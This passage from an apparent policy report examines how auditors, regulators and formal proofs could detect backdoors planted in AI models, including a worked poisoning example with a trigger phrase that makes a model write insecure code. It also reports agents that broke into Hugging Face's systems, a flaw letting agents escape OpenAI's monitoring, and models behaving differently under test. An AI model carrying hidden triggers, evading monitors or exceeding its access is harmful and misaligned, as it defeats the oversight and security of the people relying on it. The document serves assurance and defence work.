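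The promise about hacking covers a model's behaviour whatever the cause, so it would include a planted function that broke into other systems. But the outside auditor assesses the controls, and controls that monitor for known kinds of attack could work as intended and still miss insecure code that nobody had thought to check for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves, so two audits under the accord may have little in common.

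An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, almost the same as the minimum the European code suggests.

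It is harder to establish what the government does with the access. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, presents the policy mainly as a way to protect information systems against outside threats. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined other groups in a letter asking the president to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose if it keeps saboteurs from learning the tests. But it also keeps buyers from knowing whether anyone looked for planted functions, so a completed review should not reassure them on that point.

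Foreign models are the exception, because US policy explicitly mentions backdoors in them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, to assess the risks of using rival countries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors". CAISI's first large evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. This is a serious weakness, but it may well be accidental. The tests measured how models respond to known forms of attack and to politically sensitive questions, and did not search for an unknown trigger.

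Applying the word only to foreign models makes some sense, since a rival government has a motive to plant hidden functions and American courts can't easily punish it. But a poisoned document on a public website can reach an American developer's training data as easily as a Chinese developer's.

### What developers publish and what reviewers see

Leading developers usually publish a system card with each new model. It reports the results of tests for dangerous abilities, describes the safeguards and often discusses whether the model deceives its users or behaves differently when it is being tested. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable and present their evidence.

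Under the Illinois law, developers can publish the required information in a system card. This information includes the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card at least lets outsiders check whether the developer tested for planted functions, and how.

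Two 2025 reviews by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrate what outsiders may see. For one of them, METR could run GPT-5 before OpenAI released it and read some of the model's complete reasoning. OpenAI also confirmed a list of statements about the model's training and behaviour. METR could observe the behaviour directly, but it could not independently check all the statements about training, so these were closer to attestations. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the review before it was published.

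The other review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. The review gave readers an informed second opinion on the evidence, but METR did not search the weights for planted functions or claim to have done so.

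Both reviews depended on what the developer chose to offer. The European code and the Illinois law could make access depend less on the developer's goodwill, but neither guarantees that an evaluator will use that access to look for a trigger.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Evidence from the developer | Who examines it | Treatment of hidden functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, and evaluations for the most advanced models | AI Office, on request or in an investigation | No specific duty |
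| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model report, specification, test results | AI Office, and outside evaluators unless an exemption applies | Tests for "unexpected behaviours", and checks of training data for tampering |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Technical documentation and risk management | Mostly the developer, with outside bodies for some products | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate |
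| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Policies, records and internal audits | Outside certification auditor | No search of any model |
| Russia, Order 117 | Protection of data and models, criteria for unreliable answers | FSTEC sets the rules for government systems | Poisoning appears in the related testing method, whose legal status is unclear |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Published framework and internal records | Independent auditor, every year | Security of weights against unauthorised changes |
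| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None required | Approved or registered auditors, if a developer hires one | No specific duty |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and monitoring | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No "unintended" hacking, but no search for triggers |
| US early access (voluntary) | The model, 30 days before release | Federal government and some infrastructure operators | Review framework unpublished on 9 September 2026 |
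| CAISI evaluations of foreign models | None required where the weights are public | CAISI | "Backdoors" named in its instructions |
| System cards and risk reports | Test results and arguments about risk | Outside reviewers chosen by the developer | Varies by developer |

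## Which assurance levels carry over to AI systems?

Each software assurance level combines several requirements. For EAL4, a middle level of the Common Criteria, an evaluator confirms the product's version, inspects how the developer works, tests the product, reads part of its source code and tries to break in. Some of these tasks are as easy with a trained model as with a firewall, but others have no obvious equivalent. Labeling a model "EAL4" would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to assess each requirement separately.

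### Seven demands

| Demand | Does it transfer to a trained model? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version control | As it stands | A hash identifies a file of weights as well as any other file |
| Documented process | As it stands | AI developers also have staff, rules and records |
| Independent testing | With a substitute | No complete specification, so a stated domain and error rate have to replace it |
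| Source examination | With a substitute | The evaluator can read the training program and data, but not the weights |
| Full correspondence | No | No detailed design exists for the weights to match |
| Attacker-based analysis | With a substitute | Evaluators can attack a model, but have no agreed scale of effort |
| Formal proof | No, apart from narrow properties of fairly small networks | Nobody can state everything a large model should do, or prove it |

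Version control transfers most easily, provided the certificate also lists the standing instructions, filters and settings that affect the model's behaviour.

Auditors can check an AI developer's process much as they check any other company's, by reading records and interviewing staff. They usually assume that someone on the staff understands the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no audit scheme proposed so far would examine that understanding. If an AI system wrote part of the training program and nobody studied it closely, interviews could reveal very little even if the change log were complete.

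Testing carries over well to AI systems for some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or put bounds on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same record as a model without one. A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that outsiders cannot reproduce the check or that the evidence does not support the step from the results to the claim.

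With a model, the result can also depend on who seems to be running the test, whereas a firewall would treat an accredited laboratory differently only if somebody had programmed it to. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI company.

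The training program and the data are the best substitutes for source code. Anisetti and colleagues would also inspect checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, but these are no more readable than the final weights.

Full correspondence does not carry over to AI systems because no design specifies what each part of the weights is for. Repeating the training could at best show that the weights came from their stated data and training program.

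Evaluators can attack a model and, if they have the weights, search its internal activity. But they have no equivalent of the points that Common Criteria evaluators assign for the time, expertise and equipment an attack requires. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may take an expert weeks to find, but anyone who has the prompt can then use it in seconds.

Other scales are based on the harm a failure could cause. Winter and colleagues sort applications into four criticality levels by their impact on people, the environment and organisations. Industrial safety standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) and list the measures a developer must take at each level. An obvious way to cover AI would be to write new lists of measures for machine learning.

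In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that a new list of measures for AI would hardly work. The standards never state how effective the existing software measures are, so nobody can show that a new list is equally effective. Failure rates also differ. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs wrong, even with many precautions, which is 10 to 10,000 times worse. The comparison is rough, because the official targets apply only to random hardware faults and better models may have narrowed the gap since 2022. Still, giving a model the same level number as a conventional safety function could badly mislead a buyer.

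### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers published a paper with a scale of assurance levels made for AI. It came out as Brundage launched an institute called AVERI (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). The paper also proposed that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them fail.

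The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety and security. Unlike a Common Criteria evaluation, which covers one version of a product, an audit at the higher levels covers everything the company does with AI, including models it uses only internally.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Conversation with several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks, some interviews |
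| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs and data, internal safety documents, staff from several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checks for hidden abilities, checks that the audited model is the one in use |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, records of computing use, any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Continuous monitoring, study of the models' internal activity, review of major decisions as they happen |
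| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, signed evidence from the hardware, physical tests of chips, rewards for whistleblowers |

The paper estimated, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, auditors could already do AAL-1, and AAL-2 seemed possible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but the paper said they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

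The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company:

| Level | What an auditor should detect | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment, since she relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside her samples, and sophisticated fraud, since she assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her |
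| AAL-3 | Most concealment, and major training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that involves tampered monitoring, several colluding parties or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 treats the developer, as well as outsiders, as a possible adversary. This is an advance on the Common Criteria, whose methods assume an honest developer even when they assume a highly capable outside attacker.

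### A planted function at each level

A company may not know about a function planted in its model's weights, which makes this a different problem from concealment by the company. For example, an outsider could add 300 documents containing the phrase "seven herons left before noon" to a leading language model's training data, causing the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains that phrase.

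At AAL-1, the auditor talks to the model but almost certainly never types the phrase. The company truthfully states that it knows of no planted function. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about the herons.

At AAL-2 she receives part of the training data. If that part is a random 1 per cent, the chance that it includes at least one of the 300 documents is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

That sounds good, but she should expect only about three such documents among perhaps ten million others. A sentence that occurs three times in a collection of that size would hardly stand out.

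AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor has a realistic chance of finding an undocumented function. She can search all the data for odd sentences that recur in examples of bad code, and she can run trigger scanners on the weights. Her success still depends on these methods, which have worked well on simple triggers but unevenly on others.

The additional checks at AAL-4 are mainly useful if the company planted the function itself. Hardware records could expose a small, secret training run that taught the model the phrase. But if the 300 documents arrived with millions of ordinary web pages, the records would be complete and correct without revealing the function. Several audit teams would help if they searched in different ways, but not if they all used the same scanner. An auditor at the highest level could therefore correctly conclude that the company had hidden nothing from her, even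 though the function was still in the model.

### Pilots since January

Auditors have since tried some of the deeper forms of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not question the model involved.

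The same two organisations also each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

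These pilots are good evidence that outsiders with deep access find vulnerabilities the company missed. But all the vulnerabilities were in monitoring and security software, which people can read and test, so the pilots do not show that the same access would reveal an undocumented function in a model's weights.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluations. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will receive what each task requires, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. None of the tasks ITPro describes specifically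 involves searching for planted triggers.

Critics consider the arrangement too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

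Access to training data and source code goes well beyond AAL-1 on the January scale. But these evaluators have assigned questions, while an auditor at AAL-3 may examine anything that concerns her. The agreements therefore do not fit neatly on the scale, on which breadth and depth increase together.

Closer access may also weaken auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. But he said that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff find it harder to criticise them. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, which removes a financial conflict but not the conflict created by social ties. Charnock and colleagues suggest further protections, including continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter,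 and a rule that the company cannot remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

Governments have not settled this either. Experts appointed by California's governor were due to advise in November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a different scale, which handles missing evidence more simply. The scale has four ratings, and the lowest means that the evaluator did not get enough access to judge. The evaluator rates each stage of the system's life, and the lowest of these ratings becomes the overall one. A developer who refuses to show the training data therefore can't make up for it with excellent test results. This rule would be a useful addition to the AALs.

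### Proofs about neural networks

The highest software levels require mathematical proof, and researchers can prove things about neural networks too. They usually choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and try to prove that

*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*,

where *f* is the network.

One method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of values each neuron can produce. This is a simple form of abstract interpretation, which Anisetti and colleagues say must complement their own checks. The method works well on the login classifier if the saboteur set the weights by hand, using the single neuron that detects the planted phrase. That neuron counts how many of the phrase's five words are present, subtracts 4, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

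Suppose an evaluator wants to prove that no one-word change to a certain refused request will get it accepted. The request contains none of the five words, so after one change the count is either 0 or 1. Subtracting 4 gives a range from −4 to −3, so the neuron's output is always 0. If the rest of the network also keeps the score low, the proof succeeds. The proven property is true, but adding the whole phrase about herons would still get the request accepted.

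Now suppose the input also records whether the owner has reported the device stolen, and she wants to prove that the network never accepts a device reported stolen, whatever the request says. All five words may be present, so the count is between 0 and 5 and the neuron's output is between 0 and 1. An output of 1 is enough for acceptance, so the proof fails. When she looks for an input that produces this output, she finds the phrase.

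A proof can therefore expose a planted function only if the function violates the stated property and its trigger lies within the chosen inputs. If the saboteur had also planted a phrase that locked out one particular employee, the proof about stolen devices would not reveal it. The seL4 proof was much stronger in this respect because its specification described everything the kernel was allowed to do. Nobody has a comparable specification for a language model. Even a proof about the function that writes insecure code would first require a precise definition of "insecure".

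The other obstacle is the size of the network. Ranges become too wide as they pass through it because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the method gives *x* − *x* a range from −1 to 1, although *x* − *x* is always 0. More exact methods consider separate cases for which neurons are active, but *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used the program Reluplex to prove properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, though mostly for very small changes to one picture at a time. As of 2026 there is no single limit on the size of network these tools can handle, because the range of inputs matters as much as the number of weights. A tool may prove a property of a large network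 for tiny changes to one picture, yet fail to prove it of a much smaller network for all possible pictures. Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a complete frontier language model.

### Arguments instead of levels

Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed levels with assurance cases. The developer of an assurance case states a claim about a system, sets out the evidence, explains step by step why the evidence supports the claim, and lists the assumptions. A fixed level requires the same kinds of evidence for every product, whereas the developer of an assurance case chooses the evidence and has to justify the choice.

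One example is an infrared camera that detects whether a worker has entered a dangerous area. The supplier claims that the camera's information is correct, assuming the camera can detect the worker's body heat through clothing. The factory can then restrict what people wear in that area. It would not know to do this from a certificate that gave only an assurance level. The factory can also include the supplier's assurance case in its own, just as the evaluator of an identity card relies on the evaluation of its chip.

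The main objection is that two competent assessors may read the same case and disagree. Small differences can add up. Suppose a claim depends on five independent sub-claims. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident in each should be

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent, confident in all of them together. A colleague who is 80 per cent confident in each ends up at only 33 per cent. One might approve the system and the other refuse it. The developer also writes the case, and may leave out whatever weakens it.

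Supporters of assurance cases can reply that fixed levels also depend on judgment. Winter and colleagues say that trust in the auditors' competence and experience is crucial to most certification. Many gaps in the Common Criteria became visible only after Graydon and Kelly rewrote it as an argument. An assurance case at least lets assessors see which step they disagree about, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

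This reply is convincing for specialists, but less so for a buyer who wants to compare two products and has no time to read either case. A sensible compromise would require some evidence from every developer, such as hashes, access to training data and results on models with known planted functions, and have the developer base its argument on that evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a similar approach by building the evaluation around specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove.

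### A bank asks for a mid-level certificate

Brundage expects large companies to start requiring audits before they buy AI models for important work, according to The Decoder. A hypothetical bank wants a language model to read customers' complaints and propose refunds. It has chosen an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The bank normally requires EAL4 for security products, so it asks for the equivalent for the model.

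An exact equivalent does not exist, but the bank can collect a good deal of evidence:

| Evidence | How the bank could get it | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hashes of the weights, the software that runs them and all settings; the developer's signature | The bank is using the model that the developer released and the bank tested |
| Process | Model card, published reports, perhaps a management certificate | The developer describes a reasonable process |
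| Source code | Review of the bank's refund program and the software that runs the model | Reviewers found no way around the refund limits |
| Tests | 30,000 past complaints with answers checked by staff | With no serious errors, and 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 in 10,000 similar complaints would cause one |
| Attacks | An outside laboratory with the weights | The named methods found no trigger |
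| Training data | Often unavailable | None |

The bank has the model's complete weights, which auditors of closed models would normally see only at AAL-3. But it knows less about the company that trained the model than an auditor at AAL-1 would, because it has no right to inspect the company's records and may never meet anyone who worked on the training. The January paper concentrates on closed models and says that open ones raise different problems.

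If the training data is missing, the scale that uses the lowest rating as the overall rating would probably put the model in the bottom category. That category is appropriate for judging whether the model contains a planted function, but it is too severe for the bank's purpose, because the bank can limit what such a function could do.

Suppose the refund program is ordinary software that pays at most $50 automatically, no more than once a year for each account, and sends larger claims to an employee. The program ignores everything in the model's answer except the proposed amount. If somebody planted a phrase that makes the model approve any complaint, a gang with 1,000 accounts could take at most

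1,000 × $50 = $50,000

a year in automatic payments. This limit does not depend on what is in the weights. It depends on a short program that an evaluator can read in full, and on running the model where it cannot reach the network or other customers' records. An employee who trusted the model's recommendation on a larger claim could still lose the bank more, so the employee should see the complaint before the recommendation.

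The bank could then, for example, ask an evaluator to sign a statement that the model with the listed hashes made no serious errors on 30,000 complaints of the stated kinds, that the named scans found no trigger, and that automatic refunds cannot exceed the stated limit whatever the model proposes. The evaluator should not sign a statement that the model has no undocumented functions.

If the bank later trained the model on complaints it had received, the weights would change and the bank would need to repeat the tests and scans, but the limit on refunds would still hold. If the bank instead kept the same weights but let the model email customers, every hash would match and the error rate would be unchanged, but the evaluator would have to consider what a planted phrase could make the model write and to whom.
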